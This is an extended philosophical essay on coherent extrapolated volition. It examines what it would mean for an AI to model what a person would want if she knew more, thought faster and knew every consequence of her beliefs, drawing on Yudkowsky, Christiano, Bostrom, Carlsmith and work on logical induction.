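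Going back to earlier feelings could also lose convictions worth keeping. Arbital notes that Christian theology helped to produce the conviction that slavery is wrong. An AI that discarded every conviction with a false belief in its history might discard that one. Arbital therefore leaves open whether the AI should keep people's explicit moral theories wherever they can survive without much stretching, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or start again from feelings alone. Depending on the policy, the same believer could have quite different volitions after learning the same facts.

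### When a fact changes an end

The formula also fails in the cases Yudkowsky most hopes for, where learning something changes what a person wants for its own sake. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong. Bob may mistakenly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. Correcting this could change what he thinks he should do, but not his ultimate values. But he may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. If he understood it, he might state different general rules about which beings matter for their own sake. The formula would correct his beliefs about fetuses but still apply the rules he drew up while confused.

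Yudkowsky says that only Bob's "expressed" values change. He thinks of Bob's morality as something like a short computer program whose output Bob hasn't yet worked out, so Bob can be wrong about it. One could also say that Bob's values themselves changed, which would mean the AI gave him something new to want instead of discovering what he wanted all along. One piece of evidence is whether Bob would have agreed beforehand that his rule depended on the facts about consciousness. If so, Yudkowsky's description fits well, but it is much less convincing if Bob would have said that human life matters whatever consciousness turns out to be.

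*Science-informed normativity* (2022) gives a similar example. An egoist who cares only about his own pleasure comes to accept Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is a matter of degree. He can no longer think of one future person as himself, so a reasonable egoist would start to care somewhat about the people who are partly him. A utilitarian who wants as much pleasure as possible for everyone would have little to revise, so their values might end up closer together. But the egoist could also care only about the future person who resembles him most, and Parfit's view wouldn't show that this was a mistake. Philosophers also dispute the view, so an AI that included it in what a person would know if they "knew more" would be taking a side.

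### What each kind of knowledge could change

Learning particular facts, such as what is in a box or a glass, mostly changes the means a person would choose. It can also make values relevant that the person has never expressed. The friend who asked for orange juice, for example, didn't say how she ranks the other drinks.

Knowledge of consequences also works mainly on means, but it can force her to compare ends she has never had to weigh against each other. It must also be specified as of a particular date. In an example from *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds, which looks harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability may become dangerous. Nobody could have told the company about a pathogen that didn't yet exist. Großmann compares this to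 negligence law, under which courts judge an act by what people could have known at the time. The formula likewise uses the AI's present probabilities, not the eventual outcome.

Science can change the categories in which people frame their values, as it might for Bob, and it can also give them new things to want. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up entirely blank. (The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.) The hunter doesn't need the answer to hunt well. If the AI taught him computer science and he came to care about the question, the lesson would have created that wish, and his original values wouldn't determine how much weight to give it.

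Facts about the causes of a desire are different because they can turn a person against the desire itself. In the 2004 essay, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up the rest. Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of his volition. This result depends on Fred's belief about hatred, since someone who thought hatred was reason enough could learn the same fact and still want to kill.

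Bob may have a similar problem. He was raised a Christian and now regards that influence as invalid, but it may still affect his judgment about abortion without his noticing. Pointing this out would help him by a standard he already accepts. Without such a standard, learning what caused a desire gives a person little reason to abandon it, because every desire has a cause. For example, a father's love for his children has an evolutionary explanation, but that gives him no reason to love them less.

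Knowledge of what an experience is like may not consist of facts. David Lewis argued in "What Experience Teaches" (1988) that someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognize the taste, but no new information. If Lewis is right, an AI could correct every belief in its model of a person without the modeled person learning how Vegemite tastes. The AI would have to add the abilities separately, which Arbital's definition doesn't require.

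For Vegemite this hardly matters, since the AI can predict whether she would like it and use that prediction. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences for which such a prediction isn't enough. Paul argues that having a first child teaches a woman something she couldn't have known beforehand and may also change what she cares about most. She therefore can't decide in the usual way, by imagining what each life would be like for her and choosing the better one. Reports from other parents don't solve this, because she may not react as they did.

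An accurate AI could tell her how she herself would react. But suppose it predicts that as a mother she would rate motherhood at 9 and childlessness at 4, while as a childless woman she would rate childlessness at 8 and motherhood at 3. She would be glad of whichever choice she made. The formula needs one set of values, but the predictions give two that conflict. Choosing motherhood because 9 is larger than 8 assumes that both versions of her use the same scale and that the more enthusiastic one should decide.

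Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become. This is a good suggestion for someone making her own choice, because she already has the wish to discover. The AI could also take that wish into account, but it couldn't satisfy it by working out the answer for her, since she wants to find out by living that life.

### Rules for what is relevant

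If facts can change ends as well as means, someone has to decide which facts the extrapolated person receives. The simplest rule avoids this selection by giving her everything true, or at least everything the AI knows, as in Yudkowsky's later wording. The extra facts are harmless if they affect only her choice of means, since the grain of the wood doesn't change the expected value of either box. But if facts also affect her desires, no fact is certain to be harmless, and some may damage her values. The rule also leaves unclear whether she should know everything that follows from what she has learned.

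Giving the extrapolated person everything the AI knows has another problem, because that includes the AI's forecast of what she will conclude. If she trusts the AI, she may adopt the conclusion only because the AI forecast it. Several different forecasts could each come true this way, and none would show what she wanted. So the AI has to withhold at least its forecast from her.

Brandt's rule is narrower and counts a fact as relevant if it would change her desire. That excludes the grain of the wood but includes any fact that happens to have an effect. If thinking of the last digits of her social security number raises the price she will pay for chocolate, those digits count as relevant information, and her willingness to pay more counts as better informed. No one would accept this as a correction. Arbital's appeal to conditions she would endorse could exclude this case, but that is a different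 rule from Brandt's.

Brandt's rule can also miss facts that matter only in combination. The woman with the glass might still want to drink if she learned only that it came from the cleaner's cupboard, or only that the cleaner keeps bleach there in unmarked bottles, but learning both would stop her. Testing every combination of facts would avoid this problem, but it comes close to giving her every fact.

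A more respectful rule is to tell her what she would ask for. This resembles CEV's check on which desires a person wants counted. But what she would ask for depends on what she already knows. Suppose she could have the liquid tested before drinking. If it were water she would drink it and gain 1, and if it were bleach she would leave it and lose nothing. By her own probabilities, a free test raises her expected value from 0.8999 to 0.9999. That gain of 0.1 is a tenth of the value of a drink, and she might not bother with the test. By the AI's probabilities, the same test is worth 980. She doesn't ask because she lacks the knowledge that would make her ask. The Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B would never ask either.

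Consulting her as she would be if she were better informed makes the rule circular, because we must decide what to tell her before we can find out what she would ask to be told. We could avoid the circle by answering her present questions, seeing what she asks next, and continuing in rounds, much as CEV builds up its definition of wisdom. But the rounds might end before she asked about the glass.

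She might, however, ask more generally whether there is anything she would want to know before drinking. The AI could answer with the formula, counting a fact as relevant if it changes which act is best by her values, and as more important the more she stands to lose without it. This picks out the bleach and excludes the wood grain and the social security number. It seems the best rule available where her values are settled and the AI knows them. But the AI can't use it to decide which facts should be allowed to change those values, because the rule measures relevance by the values she already has.

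The AI also can't use it while it is still learning what she values. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place. Unless the AI already considers the genocide important, it may not show her the graves, and she will rank that world as high as the others. If she sees the graves in some pictures of news broadcasts and ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that she objects to news coverage of genocide rather than to genocide itself. To choose the right pictures, the AI would already need to know what she cares about, which is what it is using the pictures to learn.

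## What faster thinking adds to deliberation

Someone who has the right facts still has to think about them. The woman with the glass needs only a moment. But Giovanni, whose beliefs about the drowning child, the suit and the distant child conflict, could know every relevant fact and still not know which belief to give up. For him, "thought faster" could mean that he does more of the thinking he already does, that many copies of him work on the question at once, or that he thinks better, in ways he can't now.

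The philosopher Nick Bostrom made similar distinctions in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. Bostrom argues that any of them could eventually build the others, so the differences may not limit what they can achieve in the end. The differences matter more when the result has to represent what Giovanni would want, because he might not be able to follow the reasoning of a much cleverer mind.

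### A year in half a minute

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. The extra week in the banana example would take 0.6 seconds, and fifty years would take about 26 minutes. But nothing outside the mind would speed up, so it could do a great deal more reasoning while gaining very little new evidence. Waiting a day for the result of an experiment would feel like waiting more than 2,700 years.

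These figures matter less for CEV than they seem to, because the AI only predicts the deliberation. The "thought faster" clause in effect sets how much thinking happens in that prediction before the AI reads the answer.

Some of these predictions are easy. We can be fairly sure that Giovanni won't decide, however long he thinks, that it is good to drown children. It is much harder to predict whether he will keep buying suits. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, observed that machine learning had made little progress on tasks that people find hard and think about slowly, such as medical advice, hiring and criminal verdicts. AI has improved enormously since then, but nobody has thought about a moral question for five hundred years, so there is no actual case to check such a prediction against.

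### Why copies don't replace sequence

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that the steps of a job that must happen in order limit how much extra processors can help. The usual formula is:

Speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Here *s* is the share of the work that must happen in order, and *N* is the number of processors sharing the rest. Suppose a tenth of Giovanni's deliberation must happen in order and a thousand copies of him share the rest. The speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, so in a year the copies would get as far as one Giovanni would in about 9.9 years. With a million copies, the speedup would still be less than 10.

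Nobody has measured how much of moral thinking must happen in order, but some of it clearly must. A thousand copies of Giovanni could search for counterexamples to his favourite principle at the same time, but once one copy finds a good counterexample, Giovanni has to revise the principle before any of them can test the new version. CEV's steps from one definition of wisdom to the next must also happen in order. The copies would also share Giovanni's blind spots, so if he would never think to question his belief about the suit, a thousand copies might not either.

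Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a way to build a long deliberation out of short ones, so the sequence doesn't have to take place in one long life. A person has a few days to answer a question. During that time she can ask an oracle other questions, and it replies with whatever she would have said if she had started with that question, with the same amount of time and the same access to the oracle. She can carry out a very long calculation by doing one step, writing down the result and asking the oracle to continue from there.

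This keeps the steps in order even though nobody thinks for more than a few days at a time, but anything that doesn't fit into the written question is lost. The page can hold a gigabyte, which is plenty for most plans and proofs but may not be enough for moral growth. If people came to see slavery as a crime partly because they slowly began to feel for the enslaved, their notes might preserve the arguments but not the change of feeling.

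### Why speed doesn't replace quality

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Presumably it would have many more thoughts about food and smells, but still none about prime numbers. If some moral discovery is similarly beyond people, another fifty years of thinking won't lead them to it.

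The natural reply is that people can extend their minds in ways that dogs can't. They keep notes, build tools and set up institutions where they correct one another. Hardly anyone can multiply two fifty-digit numbers in their head, but most people could do it on paper.

Arbital makes a similar argument by comparing an adult with a four-year-old. With the oracle, the child would play terrible chess, and she would get no better at political economy because the answers would come from the same four-year-old. An adult could play chess perfectly by asking whether she would win after each possible move, with each answer depending on further questions until the game ended. The page suggests that adults can use the oracle well because they know to ask how to approach a question. Even an adult would fail if she had only a few seconds for each answer, so some minimum of uninterrupted thought seems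 necessary.

Chess is a favourable example because every line of questions ends in a position where anyone who knows the rules can see the result. Giovanni's questions would end in judgments he had made over a few days. If all those judgments required some capacity he lacked, asking more questions wouldn't supply it. The page concedes that a smarter version of the person might look back and conclude that the process was fine but she hadn't been clever enough to carry it out. It still says her considered judgment should be much wiser than her present one. That is reasonable, but wiser judgment is a lower standard than getting the right answer.

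Yudkowsky's clause avoids the dog problem by including smarter thinking as well as faster thinking. *On the limits of idealized values* illustrates a drawback of including smarter thinking. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns he can't understand. The best explanation this self can offer is an analogy with abstract jazz. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or lost its way. A very long deliberation at ordinary intelligence could also end somewhere strange, but a person like him could at least take each step.

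### Christiano's formalization

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify this kind of deliberation precisely enough to serve as an AI's goal. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of stating the goal.

Researchers record how a particular person responds to what she sees and hears, or scan her brain, and the definition uses the simplest mathematical model that fits the data. The model only has to reproduce what she would do. It doesn't have to separate her values from her beliefs, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result is no obstacle at this stage. The modelled person works out her values herself.

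The next step gives her a simulated environment containing a machine with unlimited computing power. No such machine could exist, but it is easy to describe mathematically, for example as a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory. She can use it to do research, simulate other people or design minds cleverer than her own. In *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano calls this "explicit" extrapolation, because it defines someone's values by what she would do in a favourable environment.

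Eventually she, or whatever she has built, outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI can influence the number because the simulated people can take its behaviour into account. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, his short summary of the proposal, Christiano suggests that these people could simulate the AI and watch it reason about them before deciding its reward. They wouldn't have to write down a complete theory of value, since they could use the reward to make the AI replace itself with a better one.

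The AI never has to run this computation. It only has to form reasonable beliefs about the result, much as we can guess that the person wouldn't reward torture. One commenter doubted that an AI could make even this guess from the definition. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of her brain scan, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original, and an instruction to search for the scan that produces it. We would still expect her to oppose torture because we know what people are like, but an AI that couldn't recover the scan would have no basis for that guess.

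Christiano answered that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or ask them. The commenter replied that it would first need a usable model of a human, and that nobody knew how to define "torture" for it. This objection is much weaker now than in 2012, because language models have learned from human writing how people feel about torture. But predicting what someone would conclude after ages of research on an unlimited computer is much harder. Another commenter warned that an AI unable to predict the result might use up the universe trying to compute it. If so, the speed of the thinking and the resources it required would matter after all.

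Christiano doesn't think the proposal is an adequate solution, and he says nobody would want to run an AI with these values. The proposal's advantage is that the goal is "pinned down precisely", which makes it easier to see what might go wrong. For example, if the person's values are partly selfish, her simulated self may instruct the AI to benefit the simulation instead of the woman whose brain the researchers scanned. The commenter who raised this problem thought it applied to CEV too.

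### What might happen to a person who thinks for a very long time

Another commenter asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. A perfect simulation of him would do the same. Boredom and resentment would be hard to remove from the model because no separate part of the brain produces them. Entertainment might distract him or change his values. If the simulation ended as soon as he answered, he might think mostly about his approaching death.

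Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably start by making herself an extremely pleasant place to work and creating a community to work with, perhaps from copies of herself and simulations of other people. This would deal with the loneliness but raise new problems. She might begin with an attractive companion and end up only enjoying herself. With no deadline, she could put off the question forever. She would also have to organize a society that stayed productive, and keep both its values and her own from drifting. One commenter thought this was far too hard for one person.

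Some changes in her views might come from the situation itself. Christiano points out that she would soon realize she is in a hypothetical situation, and that in her place he would change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Her new view might be correct, but it would be odd for an AI to treat it as what she had wanted all along.

Yudkowsky tries to avoid the problem of isolation by including other people from the start. He says CEV shouldn't extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", which is one reason for the phrase "had grown up farther together". So "thought faster" may be enough for a week's planning, but not for fifty years of moral reflection. He adds that CEV may exclude some social influences, and wouldn't, for example, search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. That is sensible, but someone has to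 decide which influences to exclude, like the television show, and which to keep, like moral argument.

Short sittings would also prevent boredom, since each begins with a fresh person, but errors could still pass from one sitting to the next. Arbital suggests that the person ask before each step whether it might introduce an error, repeat her checks in different ways, and ask whether merely reading an answer could mislead her. The page compares this to computing on unreliable hardware, where error correction works only if it removes more errors than it adds.

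That condition is demanding. Suppose each sitting has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious mistake. After a hundred sittings, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If checks catch nine mistakes out of ten, the chance falls to about 10 percent, but it returns to 63 percent after a thousand sittings. Checking only new steps therefore delays serious mistakes but doesn't prevent them. Later sittings must also find and repair old mistakes, which may be hardest for values, because someone whose values have drifted will use the new values to decide whether anything went wrong.

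Christiano later preferred to ask people living in the real world, under an AI's protection, what they wanted for their own future. These people would be much more like the people the AI serves than someone who had spent ages alone with an infinite computer would be.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to fix the amount of thinking in advance, at a year or fifty years. The process is then certain to end, and nobody can prolong it to get a different answer. But the limit is arbitrary, and Giovanni might accept a clever argument on the last day that he would have seen through the next morning. Christiano would allow a safety limit for ordinary calculations, perhaps a million years of running time, so that the person doesn't accidentally get stuck in an endless loop. He doesn't want such a limit on everything, because some useful calculations may take longer.

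Another option is to stop when more thinking would no longer change the answer. Arbital defines this in terms of *J*, the oracle's answers, and *R*(*J*), the answers the person would give if she could consult *J*. The answers are stable when *J* = *R*(*J*), meaning that she has considered the oracle's answers and would change nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one stable set of answers, provided that the oracle may choose some answers at random.

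This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose Ana, who has to choose between the piano and her parents' farm, is so contrary that she always rejects the oracle's advice. If it recommends the farm with probability *p*, she chooses the farm with probability 1 − *p*. The two agree only when *p* is one half, so her stable answer is a coin toss. The page describes a worse case, in which an answer acts like a virus and leads anyone who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question she is considering. That answer would be perfectly stable, as would Fred's opinion when he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B.

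Stability is more convincing if the person reaches the same answer from different starting points and after hearing the best objections. In the extreme case, she would already know everything that follows from what she knows.

Christiano's proposal instead lets the thinker decide when she has finished. This seems respectful, and she may be the best judge of whether she needs another month. But a dogmatic person would stop after ten minutes, and someone enjoying her pleasant simulated world would have a strong reason never to stop. That reason would affect the AI's prediction even if nobody ran the simulation, because the AI is predicting the choices of someone who believes her life there is real.

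Since the AI is only predicting Giovanni's thinking, it could check his answer at several points. If he would give the same answer after one year, ten years and fifty years of thought, the stopping point hardly matters. If his answer keeps changing, coming last isn't much of a reason for the AI to act on one of them.

Yudkowsky prefers to let our extrapolated selves stop things rather than start them, which may help when those selves are very distant from us. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This works because we lose almost nothing by sparing cheesecakes. But if those selves objected to a cure for cancer, and we couldn't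 understand why, obeying them would mean letting Brad die.

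## Knowing everything that follows from one's own beliefs and commitments

Someone who had already drawn every conclusion her beliefs support would have nothing left to work out, so she would never have to decide when to stop reasoning. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows.

The idea comes from the logic of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka developed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In this logic, if someone knows *p*, and *p* entails *q*, then she knows *q*. This follows because the logic treats knowing *p* as having information that rules out every situation in which *p* is false. If *p* entails *q*, then *p* is false in every situation where *q* is false, so her information rules out those situations and she knows *q*.

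People don't know everything that follows from their beliefs, and Hintikka recognized this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) quotes his remark that a person "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly when the statements are complicated. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that you can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. It also repeats the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example that many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, but most would be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content.

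Logical omniscience is still an attractive ideal for extrapolation because showing a person what follows from her own beliefs seems to add nothing that wasn't already hers. Telling Fred where the diamond is, by contrast, gives him a fact he lacked, and someone has to choose which facts to tell him.

Probability theory also requires a person to know everything that follows from her beliefs. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" entails that it is, because every statement entails every mathematical truth. A statement can't be less probable than one that entails it, so a person who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The expected-value formula used to correct the thirsty woman's beliefs about her glass relies on the same laws.

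### Being committed to a belief and having it

Isaac Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, distinguishes what a person is committed to believing from what she actually believes. For example, Jones is convinced that Bill is Joe's father, and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. He is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, though he may not have worked this out. When he does, he fulfills his commitments better without changing them. Levi says people fall short of their commitments because of poor memory, limited computing ability and emotional disturbance. Nobody fulfills all her commitments, but he thinks they show her what to improve.

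This suggests a modest reading of "thought faster", on which the extrapolated person is the actual person with her commitments fulfilled. Levi says his approach also applies to changes in value judgments, though he doesn't discuss them there. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, objects that a theory of commitments would be empty unless taking on a commitment made a person more likely to believe what it requires. A similar worry applies to values. If Ana would never accept some consequence of her views, however clearly someone explained it, then an AI that acted on it would hardly be doing what she wants.

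A person can also be committed to a conclusion without having to accept it. Jones might be certain that Sue's father-in-law is someone other than Bill. Learning what his beliefs entail would then give him a reason to doubt the marriage, or to doubt that Bill is Joe's father. He would learn that these beliefs can't all be true, but not which one to give up.

### Why more thinking doesn't reach the ideal

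Even a very long period of thinking would not produce logical omniscience. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite. We can run a program and wait, but if it never stops, we may never find that out, however long we wait.

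Drawing consequences has the same problem. If a person's beliefs include basic arithmetic, a tireless thinker could work through all possible proofs from them one by one and would eventually find each consequence. But at any given time she would have found only finitely many, and she would have no general way to tell whether a missing statement would appear later or never. Christiano's imaginary computer with unlimited memory wouldn't change this, since it would still have to work one step at a time.

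Even if she worked out every consequence of her axioms, she wouldn't have an answer to every mathematical question. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a program and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it.

Few moral disagreements depend on whether a program stops, so these results may seem to have little to do with volition. The amount of computation needed is a more practical obstacle. Suppose an AI has to check whether 300 of Ana's opinions can all be true together, and those opinions depend on 300 simpler claims, each true or false. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of those claims, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good methods skip most of the combinations, but no known method is fast in every case.

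How a mind reasons can matter more than how much it reasons. People can easily see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. But many standard algorithms, given the same problem as a logical formula, try one arrangement after another. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* reports that large classes of algorithms provably need exponential time on problems like this. A mind that reasoned only in that way could think for a very long time and still miss a fact that a better method would find quickly.

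### Betting on what hasn't been proved

A more modest ideal is to have sensible probabilities for statements that one hasn't proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how a computer program can assign them. It treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process proves theorems one by one while traders buy and sell at the current prices. The prices meet the paper's criterion if, roughly, no trader who computes trades efficiently and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

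Suppose the reasoner prices two shares at 70 cents each, one on a program's output being 0 and the other on its being 1. A trader sells both for $1.40. At most one can pay out, so the trader makes at least 40 cents. If the reasoner kept making the same mistake about other programs, the trader could repeat the trade and make unlimited profits. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore eventually add up to no more than about $1 for each such pair, even for programs nobody has yet run. Similarly, if the distant digits of π are too hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents, because a trader could profit from a price that stayed at 5 cents.

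These probabilities become coherent over time. The probabilities of theorems approach 1, those of contradictions approach 0, and if one statement entails another, the second ends up at least as probable as the first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that statements the axioms leave open, such as Gödel's, end up with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

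*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical induction as an answer to this kind of uncertainty. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power, may take extremely long to reach good probabilities, and doesn't select which questions are worth working on. It also can't always become certain that a rule holds for every number, even as it confirms more and more cases, and neither can any other computable method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit.

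Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) found a related limit in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. If every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can even define the probabilities. If only what can be proved must have probability 1, a formula can define them, but no program can compute them. Logical induction comes as close to computing them as this limit allows, since a program can compute each day's prices but not the prices they converge to.

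The weaker ideal is probably enough for extrapolation in many cases. An AI doesn't need to be certain about every distant consequence of Ana's views before recommending the farm, but it does need something to check its probabilities against. The market has proofs for this purpose, but no proof will settle whether Giovanni may buy his suit. The judgments he would make himself might settle it, if anything can.

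### Consequences that a person would reject

*On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Cindy, who tries to raise people's average well-being. Carlsmith supposes that if she knew more about the counterintuitive implications of this view, she would switch to increasing total well-being.

Suppose, for example, that a million people live in torment, each with a well-being of −100. Adding another million at −90 raises the average to −95, so Cindy's principle counts creating them as an improvement. An AI that only derived consequences from her principle would conclude that she wants these people created, but one that predicted her reaction to this consequence would conclude that she would give up the principle. CEV relies on the predicted reaction, so it can't treat everything her values entail as something she wants.

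Total well-being also has an unwelcome implication, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a well-being of 1 each, have twice the total well-being of ten billion people at 100 each. A logically omniscient Cindy would know both results. Her choice would depend on which she found harder to accept, and she couldn't derive the answer to that from either principle.

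Giovanni's case is starker because his opinions contradict one another even without an added principle. He judged first that he may not let the child drown, then that he may buy the suit, and finally that the two cases don't differ morally. These three judgments are inconsistent together, though any two of them are consistent.

Giovanni has to resolve this contradiction before he can draw any further conclusions, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. His first and third judgments imply that buying the suit is wrong. It follows that either buying the suit is wrong or he ought to burn down his house, since an "either-or" statement is true if one half of it is. But according to his second judgment, buying the suit is not wrong, so the other half must be true. This proves that he ought to burn down his house, and the same steps can prove that he ought not to.

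People don't reason like this. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that mathematicians asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false give a sensible answer about elliptic curves rather than saying that anything would follow. Some logicians have designed systems in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything. Such a system would save Giovanni's house, but he would still be committed to saying both that he may buy the suit and that he may not.

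Olsson uses Peter Gärdenfors's phrase "epistemic hell" for inconsistent belief. Someone with inconsistent beliefs can't use them to guide any inquiry, including inquiry into how to make them consistent. Levi eventually concluded that a person in this state must escape by following a routine, not by deliberating. In CEV, someone would have to choose that routine.

### Counting the repairs

Giovanni could restore consistency by giving up any one of three judgments. He could decide that letting the child drown is permissible, that buying the suit is wrong, or that the cases differ after all. All three options are equally consistent, but the first would make him callous, the second might cost him most of his income, and the third would let him carry on much as before.

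With ten separate conflicts of this kind, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of such repairs. Real conflicts are likely to overlap, which can make the number smaller. If all ten depend on the single principle that distance doesn't matter morally, he can resolve them all by giving up that principle. If he keeps it, he must give up one of the two remaining judgments in each conflict, which he can do in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. That makes 1,025 minimal repairs, still far too many for us to determine what he values from consistency alone.

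An AI could look for the repair that gives up the fewest judgments, which here means dropping the principle about distance. But a principle isn't more likely to be mistaken just because it applies to many cases. The count also depends on how we divide up his opinions, since we could write two judgments as one sentence.

A more cautious method is to accept only what follows from every minimal repair. Olsson describes a similar move in Levi's work, where two people who disagree fall back on the beliefs they share. This would leave very little for Giovanni. Under one repair he must not buy the suit, and under the other two he may, so the AI would have no advice about it. The method is safe, but it leaves unanswered the sort of question that further thought was supposed to answer.

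We could also ask Giovanni which judgment he would give up if he had to give up one. Carlsmith stipulates that Giovanni would choose the third. This is a fact about Giovanni, and it seems better evidence than a count of sentences. But it may only show which change is easiest for him. If he met the distant child's parents, he might prefer to give up the second.

One can also ask why a person must be consistent at all. Factual beliefs should be consistent because inconsistent beliefs can't all be true. That reason doesn't apply directly to values if, as Carlsmith assumes, there is no independent truth about them. He asks why consistency should be able to eliminate a person's other values instead of being one value among them, though he thinks more can be said for consistency than he covers.

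Another of his examples suggests a practical answer. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If she pays $10 each time she swaps a vacation ticket for one she prefers, after three swaps she has her original ticket and $30 less. She has a good reason to break the circle, but she could do so by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal would give her a different favourite city. Avoiding losses is therefore a reason to have some consistent order, but not to choose a particular one.

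### Whether wants have consequences

Giovanni's opinions are judgments about what is permissible, and these behave much like beliefs. Ordinary wants behave differently, because a person can want something without wanting everything it entails. A nurse wants to treat a man who has just been injured. Treating him entails that he has been injured, but she doesn't want that. If extrapolation added everything her wishes entail, it would give her a wish that he had been injured.

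The expected-value formula avoids this mistake because it scores whole outcomes. She might value no injury at 0, an injury she treats at −10, and an untreated injury at −100. Once the man is hurt, she wants to treat him, but she would have preferred no injury. Working out which outcomes are possible still requires logic.

Volition is more like belief when someone adopts a goal and learns that it requires a particular means. If Ana has decided to become a concert pianist, and this requires six hours of practice a day, she is under some pressure to accept the practice. But she can also give up the goal. Calling the practice an implicit part of her volition assumes that she would keep the goal once she understood how much practice it required.

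Wants can also conflict without either being a mistake. Ana can want both the piano and the farm while knowing she can't have both, and whichever she chooses, she may sensibly regret losing the other. A logically omniscient version of her could therefore keep both wants, but she would need to decide how much each matters to her.

### Whether the answer is already fixed

Yudkowsky thinks a person's extrapolated volition is a logical fact, even though she can't work it out. In his later account, for a given person at a given moment, "right" refers to the result of running the extrapolation on her. He compares this to the number of apples on a table. The apples are physical, but "six" is the result of applying a logical function, counting, to them. "Right" would be the result of a much more complicated function, which takes in what she values, the arguments that might change her mind, and her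 standards for telling good arguments from manipulation.

On this view, what is right for Ana is already fixed, like a digit of π that no one has computed. She can be wrong about it and can learn about it by thinking. If a trustworthy AI told her that after much thought she wouldn't want to eat cows, she would have learned something about whether eating them is right. She couldn't change what is right by taking a pill that made her want to kill people. She would then want something other than what is right, because "right", as she uses the word now, refers to the result of extrapolating her actual mind.

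Yudkowsky also answers a familiar objection, which is that Ana can sensibly wonder whether what her extrapolated self would want is really good, and this suggests that the two are not the same thing. He replies that they can be the same without this being obvious, so she might need long thought to see it. This seems right as a matter of logic, since 1591 and 43 × 37 are the same number even for someone who has to work it out. His reply removes the objection but doesn't show that the two are the same.

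If the view is correct, uncertainty about values is logical uncertainty. An AI could assign a probability to "Ana's extrapolation favours the farm" without running the extrapolation, much as it can for a digit of π it hasn't calculated. But if an imaginary thinker decides when she has finished, as in Christiano's proposal, the computation might never stop. In that case, "right" would have no result to refer to.

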